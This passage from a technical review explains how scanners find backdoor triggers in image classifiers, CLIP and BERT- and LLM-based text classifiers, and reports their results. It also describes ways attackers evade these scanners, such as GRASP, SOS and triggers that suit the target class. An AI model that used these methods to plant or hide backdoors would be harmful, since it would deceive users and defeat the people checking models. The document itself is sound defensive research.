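A source-specific backdoor acts only on images from one class. For example, it might make a network classify stop signs, but no other signs, as speed limits. The left half of the inequality then fails, because the planted trigger doesn't work on every image. If a trigger makes a digit classifier label only 3s as 8s, it succeeds on about one in nine of the images that are not already 8s. The search requires a 99% success rate, so it rejects this trigger.

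The remedy is to search each pair of source and target classes separately, using only images from the source class. Wang and colleagues planted a backdoor for one pair of digits and detected it this way. This should also work for the next-digit backdoor, in which ten of the 90 pairs should have unusually small masks. But a network with N classes requires N(N − 1) searches, which is 90 for digits, 1,806 for the traffic signs and 999,000 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

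### Spending effort on the most promising class

Even searching one class at a time, rather than every pair, was slow. Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class for the YouTube network, or 5.2 hours in all, and a full scan could take 17 days for the two larger Trojan Attack networks. At 14.6 seconds each, searching every pair of YouTube faces would take about nine months. They found that the first few steps of each search gave a rough answer and the remaining steps mostly refined it. So they stopped all the searches early, then finished only the 100 classes with the smallest masks and another 100 chosen at random to estimate the normal spread. This cut the time for the YouTube network by 75%, to 1.3 hours, and still found the target class.

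The shortcut fails if the target class's patch shrinks slowly at first. Shen and colleagues describe a TrojAI network with 14 classes in which the target's patch was still larger than most others after ten steps, so a defender who kept only the five classes with the smallest patches would have discarded it. Across the first four TrojAI rounds, this early selection correctly classified only 58% of models on average as clean or backdoored.

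Their own method, K-Arm, borrows from the problem of a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to balance playing the machine that has paid best so far against trying the others. In K-Arm, each machine (or "arm") is a search for one target class or for one pair of classes. The method works as follows:

1. It runs every search for two short rounds, each of which tries to find a smaller working patch than the last.
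2. It then gives each search a score, which adds the rate at which the patch has been shrinking to a constant divided by its current size.
3. In each later round, it continues the search with the highest score 70% of the time and a random one 30% of the time.
4. It stops when it finds a sufficiently small patch or runs out of time.

Early on, all the patches are large and the score depends mostly on how fast they shrink. Later, as progress slows, it depends mostly on size. With the researchers' constant of 100,000, size adds 100 points for a patch of size 1,000 and 333 for one of size 300. In one network, the target's patch stayed larger than many others until the fifth round, when it stood out. K-Arm had kept returning to it because it was still shrinking after the patches for clean classes had stopped. K-Arm counts a network as backdoored if its smallest patch falls below a fixed size,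 300 for the TrojAI models, rather than using the anomaly index, so it doesn't have to finish the search for every class.

With a thousand classes, even two rounds per class take a lot of computation, so K-Arm first uses clean images to discard classes that are unlikely to be the target. An attacker who labels many stamped images as the target class also teaches the network to associate that class with the ordinary features in those images, so the target's score tends to be high even without the trigger. For backdoors that act on all classes, K-Arm keeps a class only if its score is in the top quarter on at least 65% of the clean images. On ImageNet, this cut the number of searches from 1,000 to 20.

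An attacker who knows about this filter can train the network to keep the target's score low on clean images. Shen and colleagues tried this on ten networks, and at one setting their method's detection rate fell from 100% to 40%. But the networks' accuracy on clean images also fell, from 80% to 65.5%, which a customer would probably notice.

On the first TrojAI round, K-Arm took 276 seconds per model and was 90% accurate, while Neural Cleanse took 624 seconds and was 72% accurate. Rounds two to four had more classes and included source-specific backdoors. On these rounds, Neural Cleanse would have needed over 30,000 seconds per model, while the full version of K-Arm took 204 to 341 seconds and was 89% to 91% accurate. According to Reese and colleagues, K-Arm took 62% to 99% less time overall than Neural Cleanse and another scanner, ABS.

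K-Arm was also more accurate than an exhaustive search. Shen and colleagues explain that Neural Cleanse searches as hard for patches for clean classes as for the target, and so finds small patches for them too. Much of K-Arm's advantage came from also searching in the opposite direction for each suspicious pair of classes. If two signs look alike, a small patch turns either into the other, but a planted backdoor works in only one direction. Adding this check raised accuracy on rounds two to four from about 78% to 89%.

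K-Arm still missed some backdoors. In a sample of 400 backdoored TrojAI models, the target class had the smallest patch in only about 90%. Networks that find and label several objects in one picture were even harder to scan, because the trigger can sit near any object and affect any of the boxes the network draws. Reese and colleagues report that existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, took an average of 50 hours to check one such network in a competition that allowed ten minutes.

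### Searching without a mask

K-Arm changed the order of the searches but kept the mask-and-pattern objective. The formula x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ multiplies two unknowns, the mask m and the pattern Δ. For a given pixel, the slope of x′ with respect to the pattern is m, and its slope with respect to the mask is Δ − x. If the mask is zero at a pixel, changing the pattern there has no effect, so the pattern's gradient gives no information about which color would help. The search can stall there, much as it did at the switched-off unit in the invented network. The penalty on |m| is also a problem because it is the same for 70 fully replaced pixels as for 700 pixels changed by a tenth.

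Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, found that in practice Neural Cleanse often settled in local minima and returned patches made of many faint changes. When they used it to find a patch that would make an untampered network classify planes as dogs, the patch changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels and worked on 66% of the images. Deleting the faintest changes soon made the patch fail.

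The method drops the mask and gives each pixel two adjustable numbers, one for brightening and one for darkening. Each passes through a tanh function, an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends, scaled to run from no change to the largest possible change. Because "no change" is at a flat end of each curve, the search can leave a pixel there. On a single curve from full darkening to full brightening, "no change" would be at the steepest point, where the search is unlikely to stop. With the two curves, the plane-to-dog patch needed 39 pixels and worked on 83% of the images.

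The difference between the methods was larger on ImageNet. To make an untampered network classify sea turtles as kangaroos, Neural Cleanse changed about 27,000 pixels and succeeded on 28% of images it had not used in the search. The new method changed 822 pixels, succeeded on 70%, and took 4 minutes instead of 9. On average, it was 2.15 times as fast as Neural Cleanse. Most of the Neural Cleanse patches also stopped working when the image was rotated by two degrees, so they would be of little use as physical stickers.

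Detection improved much less. Tao and colleagues put their optimizer into K-Arm and tested it on 300 TrojAI models, and accuracy rose by 2%. This may be because a better optimizer also finds smaller patches for clean classes, as in the kangaroo example, and detection depends on how much smaller the target class's patch is. The gain was clearer for a backdoor whose trigger warps the whole image. The four networks with this backdoor scored between 1.03 and 1.74 with Neural Cleanse, below the threshold of 2, and between 2.25 and 3.15 with the new optimizer.

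Attackers can also make the search harder. According to Reese and colleagues, a backdoored network's response often changes gradually as an input moves away from the trigger, which gives a gradient search a slope to follow. The GRASP attack alters how quickly the response changes near the trigger, and it evaded gradient-based detection while the backdoor still worked.

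## Searching inside the network: neurons, features and image-wide triggers

Neural Cleanse and K-Arm adjust an image's pixels and track how the class scores change, using the layers in between only to compute gradients. A defender who has the weights can also read and overwrite the activations in those layers. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduced a backdoor scanner based on this idea. The name stands for Artificial Brain Stimulation, after a technique from the nineteenth century that applies an electric current to selected neurons in a brain and records the effect.

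Liu and colleagues reasoned that the stamp is usually the only difference between a poisoned training image and its clean original, so gradient descent learns it as a strong feature of the target class. They expected one or a few units ("neurons") to represent that feature. When such a unit's activation falls in a certain range, the network predicts the target class, whatever else is in the image.

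### Setting one unit by hand

Suppose α is the activation of a unit in a middle layer, and an ordinary image gives it the value 20. In this invented network, the target class's score depends on it as follows, and the best competing class always scores 2:

score = ReLU(α − 60) − 2·ReLU(α − 70)

At α = 20 both ReLUs are off, so the score is zero. The score rises from zero at 60 to 10 at 70, then falls back to zero at 80. The network therefore predicts the target class when α is between 62 and 78. A gradient search starting from the ordinary image gives no information about this peak, because the slope at α = 20 is zero. A defender who sets α to 70 by hand raises the score to 10.

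For each unit, ABS runs the network on a clean image, holds the other activations in the layer at their observed values, and traces how each class score changes as that unit's activation varies. In a ReLU network this curve is made of straight pieces, and an algorithm can find every turning point exactly, layer by layer. But k layers of N units can produce on the order of N^k pieces in the worst case, and the exact method took hours on a large network.

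ABS therefore samples the curve. It tries values on both sides of the observed activation and runs the rest of the network for each, until all the curves have straightened out. Where three neighboring samples don't lie on a line, it adds more between them. A narrow peak could still fall between samples, so ABS staggers the sampling points from class to class. When it finds a bend in one class's curve, it samples all the curves more densely there.

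ABS next picks out suspicious units. For each unit and class, it measures how far the score rises from its observed value to its peak, and keeps the smallest rise over all the clean images, since a trigger has to work on every image. A unit's points are its largest rise among the classes minus its second-largest. Suppose one unit raises the score for planes by 12 and no other score by more than 1, while another raises planes by 14 and ships by 13. The first gets at least 11 points. The second gets only 1, and it probably represents something that planes and ships share. ABS keeps the ten units with the most points.

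### From a suspicious unit to a trigger

A high peak does not prove a backdoor exists, because setting an activation by hand can put the network in a state that no image produces. In one backdoored digit network, Liu and colleagues found an innocent unit and a compromised unit with similar curves. When they ran all their images through the network, the innocent unit never rose above 1.8, too low for its curve to start climbing, while an image with the trigger drove the compromised unit to 10.4.

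So ABS has to find an input that moves the unit. It uses the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse with a different objective:

minimize: w1·(change in the layer's other activations) − w2·(activation of the chosen unit) + w3·|m| − w4·SSIM(x, x′)

SSIM is a standard score for how alike two images look, with 1 for identical images. The weights w1 to w4 are fixed. The target class does not appear in this formula, but according to the *ABS* code repository, the version entered in the TrojAI competition adds a term that raises the target class's score. In a clean network the search usually fails, because units share features and the pixels that raise one unit also change others. A unit that responds to a planted trigger is easier to change without affecting others.

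ABS uses 30% of its clean images for this search, then pastes the resulting trigger onto the others to measure the trigger's attack success rate. The released code reports a backdoor when the rate exceeds 88%, according to *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022).

### How well ABS works

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean networks, covering seven architectures and six datasets, and gave it one clean image per class. They planted 170 of the backdoors themselves, using five patches, two faint patterns spread over the image and two Instagram photo filters. The recovered triggers worked on at least 90% of the test images in almost every backdoored network. The lowest rate was 77%, for a road-sign detector, compared with 5% for its clean counterpart. The gap between backdoored and clean networks was smallest for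 one type of network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, where recovered "triggers" reached 80% in two of 20 clean networks.

The paper also lists detection rates for seven groups of networks that classify small photographs or traffic signs, but the rates for ABS and Neural Cleanse aren't comparable. Those for ABS are average success rates of the recovered triggers, while those for Neural Cleanse are the share of networks it flagged. ABS scored 97% to 100%, and Neural Cleanse scored 60% to 78% on pixel triggers, even with the full training set. Both scored 100% on another traffic-sign network, which the researchers had downloaded. The gap between backdoored and clean networks is better evidence for ABS, and so is its speed, which depends on the number of units and hardly at all on the number of classes. On a face-recognition network with 2,622 classes, ABS finished in about five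 hours, and Neural Cleanse had not finished after 96.

ABS needs a mask limit at least as large as the trigger, although Liu and colleagues say it works for triggers of any size. When the limit was that large, the recovered patch succeeded on at least 85% of images, for triggers covering up to a quarter of the image. When the mask was limited to 6% of the image, the patch recovered for a trigger covering 14% succeeded on only 33% of images.

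They also scanned 30 networks from a public repository. In one age classifier, the recovered patch caused 88.1% of 1,000 test images to be classified as "25 to 32", while the rate for the other 14 age classifiers stayed below 60%. They called the network "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty". Without the training data, they couldn't tell whether someone had planted the behavior.

ABS assumes that a single unit is enough to set off the backdoor. This held in the networks Liu and colleagues studied, which had two to eight compromised units on average, any one of which led to a working trigger. They tried to break the assumption by adding three penalties to training, each meant to spread the backdoor over many units. ABS still detected all these networks, but it had to examine 40 units instead of 10.

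*On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) describes a backdoor that acts only when an image contains both a yellow triangle and a red square, and reports that it easily gets past ABS. A review, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), adds that ABS can't handle several triggers for the same class. ABS could in principle stimulate groups of units, but a layer of 10,000 units has about 50 million pairs to test.

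*A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019), which used its own implementation of ABS, is the closest thing to an independent replication. On small photographs, ABS detected the standard Trojan Attack in nearly 100% of cases, which agrees with the original results. It often failed when the trigger and the network were optimized together to evade it, especially with large triggers. In *FaceHack* (2020), Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos could not test ABS on their face-recognition networks because the released program worked on only one dataset.

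### Triggers that change every pixel

A search for a mask and a pattern can miss a trigger that works like a photo filter. For example, a filter might fade a 32-by-32 grayscale image by turning each brightness x into 0.8x + 40. The formula x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ can express this with a mask of 0.2 and a pattern of 200 at every pixel. But the mask then sums to about 205, compared with 16 for a 4-by-4 patch, so the size penalty pushes the search away from it. The formula can't express a filter that increases contrast, such as 1.5x − 60, because it would need a mask value of −0.5.

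A warp shifts the contents of an image slightly, as if someone had stretched the paper it was printed on. If the shift is half a pixel, each new value is the average of two neighbors. A pixel of brightness 10 next to another 10 stays at 10, but next to a 200 it becomes 105. A fixed mask and pattern always give a pixel of brightness 10 at a given position the same new value, so they can't produce both results.

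*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a small, smooth warp as its trigger. Nguyen and Tran report that people are poor at noticing subtle warps, while machines are excellent at it. They also report that no existing defense recognized or removed their backdoor. They found that networks tended to learn pixel-level artifacts of the warping instead of the warp itself.

Other attackers train a second network that generates a different pattern for each image. The generator is then the trigger, and a pattern made for one image may not work on another.

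A pixel search may still find a substitute for such triggers, as Tao and colleagues' optimizer did for a warp. But the substitute is little use for detection if it barely differs from what the search finds in a clean network.

The trigger can instead be described as a function F that takes an image and returns a changed image. ABS uses a limited form of F for filters, replacing the mask and pattern with a single layer that computes each new pixel from the old one and the maximum, minimum and average of its surroundings. A more flexible F could express a warp or a generated pattern, but it could also repaint every picture as a plane, which any network would classify as "plane". The size penalty rules out such solutions for patches, but image-wide triggers need a different restriction. The two main methods base theirs on the network's activations.

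### FeatureRE: a shared slice of feature space

*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) presents a method called FeatureRE. (Its first author, Zhenting Wang, is not the Wang who wrote Neural Cleanse.) The method splits a network in two at its last convolutional layer, the type of layer that scans an image for local patterns. The first part, A, turns an image into a list of activations called features, and the second part, B, turns the features into class scores.

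A trigger has to work whatever the image shows. So they expected a few features to take the same values on every triggered image, while the others vary with its contents. Suppose there are three features and the trigger sets the third to 7. Clean images are scattered through three-dimensional space, while triggered images all lie on the plane where the third feature is 7. With more features, the same idea reads

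H = {a : m ⊙ a = m ⊙ t}

where a is the list of features, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, m marks the features that belong to the trigger, and t holds their values. Wang, Mei and colleagues call H a hyperplane. They checked the idea on networks backdoored with six different attacks, and most triggered images did have similar values on the relevant features. FeatureRE then searches for the hyperplane and the trigger function together:

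minimize over F and m: L(B((1 − m) ⊙ a + m ⊙ t), y_t)

where a = A(x) and t = the mean of m ⊙ A(F(x)) over the clean images

subject to: ‖F(x) − x‖ ≤ τ1, std(m ⊙ A(F(x))) ≤ τ2, |m| ≤ τ3

The first line takes the features of a clean image, replaces the marked ones with t, and pushes the prediction toward the target class y_t. The values in t come from images that F has changed, so real images can produce them. F is a UNet, a type of neural network that turns one image into another. The first constraint keeps the changed image close to the original. The second limits the standard deviation (std) of the marked features across changed images, so they stay nearly constant and lie on a hyperplane. The third limits the mask to 5% of the features.

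The search alternates between improving F and improving m. FeatureRE reports a backdoor if overwriting the marked features sends more than 80% of clean images to the target class. This check is weaker than ABS's, which pastes the recovered trigger onto real images and runs the whole network.

The table shows results on networks that classify small photographs. For each type of trigger, Wang, Mei and colleagues trained 20 backdoored and 20 clean networks and gave the scanners ten clean images per class.

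| Trigger | Backdoors K-Arm found | Backdoors ABS found | Backdoors FeatureRE found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Photo filter | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Warp | 9 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| New pattern for each image | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

K-Arm and ABS raised no false alarms, and FeatureRE raised one in each set of 20 clean networks. FeatureRE's detection accuracy averaged 93% when smaller tests on digits and traffic signs were included. K-Arm scored 50% on filters, the same as a scanner that labeled every network clean.

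The method also gives a way to repair a network. Flipping the sign of the marked features cut the average attack success rate from 96.76% to 0.26% and hardly changed accuracy on clean images.

An attacker who knows about FeatureRE can train the network to mix the trigger's features with ordinary ones. In the developers' test, this lowered detection accuracy from 98% to 65%, but it also lowered the network's accuracy on clean images from 94.3% to 87.4% and the attack success rate from nearly 100% to 93.7%. A customer who knows what accuracy to expect might notice the drop on clean images.

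### UNICORN: finding a space where the trigger is simple

The same group took another approach a year later. A filter that tints a photograph yellow changes the red, green and blue values of every pixel by different amounts. Suppose a program first rewrites each pixel as one number for brightness and two for color. The filter might then do no more than replace one of the color numbers with a constant. In this new description the trigger is again a mask and a pattern. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, write this as

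x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ t)

where φ converts the image from pixels to the other description and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ leaves the image unchanged, the formula is that of Neural Cleanse.

The defender doesn't know which φ the attacker's trigger calls for, so UNICORN learns it. Two UNets, P and Q, stand in for φ and φ⁻¹, and the search adjusts them together with the mask and the pattern. It minimizes the loss for the target class on x′ = Q((1 − m) ⊙ P(x) + m ⊙ t), subject to four constraints:

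- Converting an image and converting it back must return nearly the same image: ‖Q(P(x)) − x‖ < 0.01.
- The mask may cover at most 10% of the new space.
- The changed image must look like the original, with an SSIM score above 0.85.
- A small set of activations must be enough to produce the target class, whatever the others are.

The fourth constraint serves the same purpose as FeatureRE's hyperplane. UNICORN takes up to 10% of the activations in the last convolutional layer from a changed image and the rest from a different, clean image, and the network must still output the target class. When Wang, Mei and colleagues tested this with the real trigger in a patch-backdoored network, using 100 random clean images, the attack still succeeded 95.32% of the time.

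In tests on one architecture, recovered triggers succeeded on an average of 94.25% of images with the constraint and 64.56% without it. P and Q are flexible enough to produce many changes that lower the loss during the search, and without the constraint most of them probably have little to do with the backdoor.

Across eight attacks, nine architectures and two sets of photographs, the triggers UNICORN recovered worked on an average of 95.60% of images not used in the search. The attacks were three pixel patterns, three Instagram filters, the warp from *WaNet*, and one that rounds colors to fewer levels. On one architecture, Neural Cleanse's patches worked on about 90% of images for the pixel patterns, 64% to 74% for the filters, 62% for the warp and 56% for the rounded colors.

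A recovered trigger can work well in a clean network too, so detection has to be tested separately. UNICORN found all 20 networks with filter backdoors, while Neural Cleanse found two. For warps, UNICORN found 18 of 20 and Neural Cleanse found eight. Each method raised one false alarm among 20 clean networks. K-Arm was slightly better than UNICORN on pixel patterns, finding all 20 with no false alarms, while UNICORN found 19. None of the eight attacks generated a new pattern for each image. Attacks that do may be harder for UNICORN than for FeatureRE, since UNICORN's mask and pattern stay the same for every image, even in the new space.

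All these figures for FeatureRE and UNICORN come from their developers. The comparisons with ABS are not fully independent either, because Shiqing Ma co-authored all three papers. The tests used attacks the developers already knew about, apart from the one they designed against FeatureRE.

### Image-text models

The searches so far rely on a fixed list of classes, which CLIP, an image-text model from OpenAI, doesn't have. One part of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers (an embedding), and another part does the same for text. Training places the embeddings of matching images and captions close together. To classify a picture, a user writes a short description of each possible class and picks the one whose embedding is closest to the picture's, so an attacker's target could be almost any phrase.

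Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InverTune*, find the target before they look for the trigger. They compute one faint pattern that, added to any image, makes the model misclassify it, without specifying as what. In a backdoored model, the errors tend to fall on the attacker's target. They then choose the class whose share of the predictions grows the most:

y_t = argmax over y of (P_adv(y) − P_clean(y))

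Here P_adv(y) and P_clean(y) are the shares of images that the model assigns to class y with and without the faint pattern. In a model backdoored to answer "mushroom", the pattern raised that class's share by 97.23 percentage points. The only other notable gain was 2.13 points, for "agaric", a kind of mushroom. The method still needs a list of candidate classes that includes the target. All four targets in the experiments were classes from ImageNet, which also supplied the test images.

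Once the target is known, Sun and colleagues reuse the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse. Their objective is a weighted sum of four terms. One pulls the stamped image's embedding toward the target text and away from the other classes' text. The others keep the embedding near that of the original image, keep the two images looking alike, and keep the mask small. Against six attacks, the recovered triggers succeeded on 76% to 91% of images. The rate was 91% for the warping attack, even though a mask and pattern can't express a warp, so the search must have found a different trigger that works as a substitute.

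The substitutes were good enough for repair. Sun and colleagues found the units that responded to each one and retrained them to react as they do to clean images. Against BadCLIP, an attack designed for CLIP, the retraining reduced the success rate of the attacker's own trigger from 98.36% to 0.49%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 58.3% to 55.3%. For the warp, the success rate fell from 96.18% to 0.09%. When they skipped the inversion and used the faint pattern from the first step instead, the attacks still succeeded 53% of the time on average.

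### Cleaning the image instead of searching the model

A defender who can't see inside the model can try to remove triggers from incoming images. TRIM, the method in *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026), splits each image into regions and repaints them one at a time with plausible content. If repainting a region changes the model's answer, TRIM treats that region as a possible trigger and returns a cleaned image with all such regions repainted. It needs no clean samples and doesn't recover a trigger from the model itself.

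On small photographs with five kinds of trigger, TRIM cut the average attack success rate from 97.94% to 3.77%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 91.9% to 85.8%. It did worse against patterns generated for each image, which still succeeded 16.34% of the time.

Despite the paper's title, the larger triggers in its size test were only 7 by 7 pixels. TRIM also skips any region that covers more than a quarter of the image, since repainting the main object would change a clean model's answer too. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy did not test a photo filter or a warp. TRIM would probably miss both, because neither occupies a region that it could repaint separately.

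## Searching over words when the input is text

The image searches all depend on small steps, such as changing a pixel from 40 to 41, that change the target class's score slightly. Text has no such steps. A text classifier splits its input into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list. In BERT, a language model on which many text classifiers are built, the list has 30,522 entries and "way" is number 2126. The order of the list is unrelated to meaning, so a search can't find a useful direction by moving from 2126 to 2127.

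The defender could instead try every candidate. That is practical for a single token, but three tokens from a 30,000-token vocabulary give 2.7 × 10^13 possibilities. At a million candidates per second, the search would take over ten months for each suspected target class. Some newer models have vocabularies of 150,000 tokens, for which the same search would take more than a century.

Inside the network, however, the model replaces each token's number with an embedding, which in BERT is a list of 768 numbers. Gradient descent can adjust an embedding much as it adjusts a patch, but the result is usually not the embedding of any word. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes a TrojAI classifier whose trigger was the word "immensity". A search found an embedding that flipped all 20 clean sentences to the target class, but the nearest word, "lankan", flipped only a quarter of them.

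### A probability for every word

PICCOLO represents the unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for each of 7,000 common words, and gives the model the average of those words' embeddings, weighted by probability. If one word has probability 1, the average is exactly that word's embedding, so the modified model treats ordinary text as the original did. Because the average changes smoothly with the probabilities, gradient descent can raise the probability of words that push clean sentences toward a suspected target class.

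Searching over whole words matters because BERT splits the trigger "immensity" into "im", "men" and "sity". An earlier method, GBDA, searched for the three tokens independently and found "im", "van" and "duty". No combination of its most likely candidates flipped more than 70% of the sentences. In PICCOLO, raising the probability of "immensity" raises the probability of all three pieces together and in order, and the search found the trigger. When Liu and colleagues searched over separate tokens instead, accuracy on one set of TrojAI models fell from 90.7% to 81.9%.

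Long triggers are harder to find. Another TrojAI model had the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". No single word or pair of words from it worked well, but the three words "discern belief commentator" did. PICCOLO ranked "commentator" only 330th in its list of likely words, so an exhaustive search for this set among the top 330 words would cover almost six million sets of three.

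PICCOLO therefore doesn't try to recover such a trigger. It takes the 20 to 40 likeliest words and tests them singly and in pairs. If none flips more than 90% of the clean sentences, it checks whether the classifier is unusually sensitive to the mere presence of any of them. For the word "belief", the check works as follows:

1. Insert "belief" into half of a set of ordinary sentences.
2. Train a simple linear model to tell the two halves apart from the classifier's summary embedding, the list of numbers it computes for a whole sentence. The weights θ show which entries of the summary encode the word's presence.
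3. Vary each entry of the summary over its usual range and record how far the target class's score moves. This gives each entry an importance I.
4. Multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results.

Suppose θ is (3, 0, 1). If the importances are (10, 1, 2), their dot product with θ is 32, and the classifier relies on the entries that reveal the word. If the importances are (1, 10, 2), the dot product is 5, and the classifier makes little use of those entries. In the model with the seven-word trigger, "belief" scored 193, while the highest score in a clean model was 119. Liu and colleagues set the threshold at 170 by experiment. Without this check, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 76.9%.

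The PICCOLO paper reports a ROC-AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 text models, 1,932 of them backdoored. ROC-AUC measures how well a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones, with 0.5 for chance and 1.0 for a perfect ranking. GBDA reached 0.70, and T-miner, which trains a second network to generate triggers, reached 0.53.

PICCOLO detected only 53% to 58% of the backdoored models when Liu and colleagues chose trigger words that were not in its 7,000-word list. Enlarging the list to 21,000 words raised the detection rate to at least 85%, but their graphics processor did not have enough memory for a longer one.

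### Lowering the temperature

Several of the same researchers also developed DBS, which searches over tokens. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, represent each position in the trigger as a weighted mix of every token in the vocabulary. The share of token j in the mix is

α_j = exp(w_j / T) / Σ_k exp(w_k / T)

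where w_j is a score that the search adjusts and T is the temperature. Suppose there are only three tokens, A, B and C, with scores 2, 1 and 0, and that each embedding is a single number: 10 for A, 40 for B and 70 for C.

| Temperature | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Mixed embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 30.4 |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 22.7 |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 14.5 |
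| 0.25 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% | 10.6 |

The scores are the same in every row. At a temperature of 2, the mixed embedding of 30.4 belongs to no token, and the model's response to it means little because the model was never trained on such inputs. At 0.25, the mix is almost exactly token A's embedding.

A search that starts at a low temperature gets stuck. At 0.25, a small rise in C's score increases C's share almost 60 times less than at 2, so a search that has settled on A is unlikely to move to C. Shen and colleagues found many local minima at low temperatures, most of them real tokens that flipped few predictions.

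DBS therefore starts at a relatively high temperature and checks the loss at regular intervals. If the loss is small enough, it halves the temperature. If not, it multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, adds random noise to the scores and searches again. Unlike most optimizers, DBS can detect when it is stuck in a local minimum. The attacker trained the model to respond to the trigger, so the planted trigger must have a very small loss, and a larger loss means the search hasn't found it.

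Shen and colleagues tested DBS on 1,584 TrojAI models that judged sentiment, picked out names or answered questions. Detection accuracy ranged from 90.5% to 97.5%, compared with 78% to 90% for the next-best method, and a scan took 3 to 10 minutes. They set the detection threshold using models they knew to be clean or backdoored, which a defender with one suspicious model doesn't have. On 60 backdoored models, unlearning the recovered triggers cut the attack success rate from about 98% to 6%.

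An attack called SOS was harder to detect. It trains the model to ignore incomplete triggers, which leaves fewer partial successes to guide the search. DBS classified 87.5% of the models in this test correctly, but only with a looser threshold.

### Growing a trigger one token at a time

A search can also use gradients while trying only real tokens. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to shortlist promising token swaps, runs the model on a sample of them, and keeps the best. GCG accepts any string that works, whether or not anyone planted it as a trigger.

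Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, search without gradients. They score every token individually, keep the best 20, extend each with every other token, and keep the best 20 pairs. They then extend those pairs to sequences of three in the same way. If a new token can go in any position, a 30,000-token vocabulary gives 30,000 + 20 × 30,000 × 2 + 20 × 30,000 × 3 candidates, or about three million, compared with 27 trillion possible three-token sequences.

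This search works only if parts of the trigger have some effect on their own. Liu and colleagues considered a similar search for PICCOLO and found that it failed on the seven-word trigger. The search dropped "discern" at the start because other single words scored higher. A backdoor trained with SOS would probably defeat this kind of search too.

Ordinary words that suit the target class also make the trigger harder to find. If the target is "positive", adding "magnificent" to a negative review raises the target's score in any sentiment classifier, backdoored or not. An attacker has little reason to use such a word, since it looks out of place in a negative review. In one backdoored model with the trigger "Tell me seriously", a plain ranking put "Effective" first and "seriously" 830th of about 30,000 tokens. The full phrase ranked 1,892nd among three-token sequences.

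The defender could ban words that suit the target class, but it is hard to decide how strict the ban should be. The backdoored model gave "seriously" by itself at least a 98% probability of being positive, so a strict ban would remove the trigger too. Li and colleagues banned about 6,100 tokens and added a penalty for candidates whose activations resemble those of clean samples from the target class. In five small backdoored models, "seriously" then ranked among the top five single tokens. The full phrase ranked first in one model and second in another.

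Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, replaced the ban with a better penalty. For a candidate z and a suspected target class, they minimize

J(z) = M(z) + λ·C(z)

M(z) is the probability of the correct class minus that of the target class, averaged over clean samples from other classes with z added. It falls toward −1 as z flips more predictions. C(z) compares two directions in one of the model's inner layers: the way z shifts a sample's activations, and the way from that sample to ordinary samples of the target class. It is 1 if the two directions match and 0 if they are unrelated. "Effective" makes a negative review look more like a positive one, so its penalty is large. A planted trigger changes the prediction by a different route. With λ = 50, the scores for the "positive" class in the same backdoored model were:

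| Token | M | C | J | Rank by M | Rank by J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 16.6 | 1 | 2,354 |
| infectious | 0.437 | 0.238 | 12.3 | 7 | 554 |
| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 5.8 | 830 | 2 |

At this setting, the penalty largely determines the ranking, because M lies between −1 and 1. Li and colleagues choose λ and the layer by planting a known trigger, "nb cf", in copies of the suspicious model and seeing which settings detect it, so they don't need separate models known to be clean.

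One experiment compared CSO-LLM with DBS and PICCOLO on versions of Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, that sorted questions into seven topics. It used ten clean models, plus 20 backdoored models for each trigger.

| Method | Backdoors found, "Tell me seriously" | Backdoors found, "mb" | False alarms | Tokens of "Tell me seriously" recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 1 of 10 | 55 of 60 |
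| DBS | 7 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 60 |
| PICCOLO | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 60 |

Both older methods did far worse here than in tests by their developers, who had tuned them on TrojAI models. PICCOLO doesn't aim to recover exact triggers, so the last column is a little unfair to it. In a smaller model with only two classes, PICCOLO found between four and nine of every ten backdoors and raised no false alarms.

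CSO-LLM is accurate but slow, taking about 23 hours to scan a small two-class model on one GPU, compared with 8 minutes for DBS and an hour for PICCOLO. A faster version that searches over embeddings took 20 minutes and detected backdoors almost as well, but it can't identify the trigger.

An attacker who knows about the penalty can choose a trigger that suits the target class. CSO-LLM still detected all ten models with the trigger "magnificent", but none of the ten with "fabulous magnificent". However, the two-word trigger was not well hidden. Other positive words, such as "outstanding", also set off the backdoor, with a median success rate of 42%, and ONION, an input filter that deletes words that make a text improbable, removed the trigger.

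### Triggers that lengthen the answer

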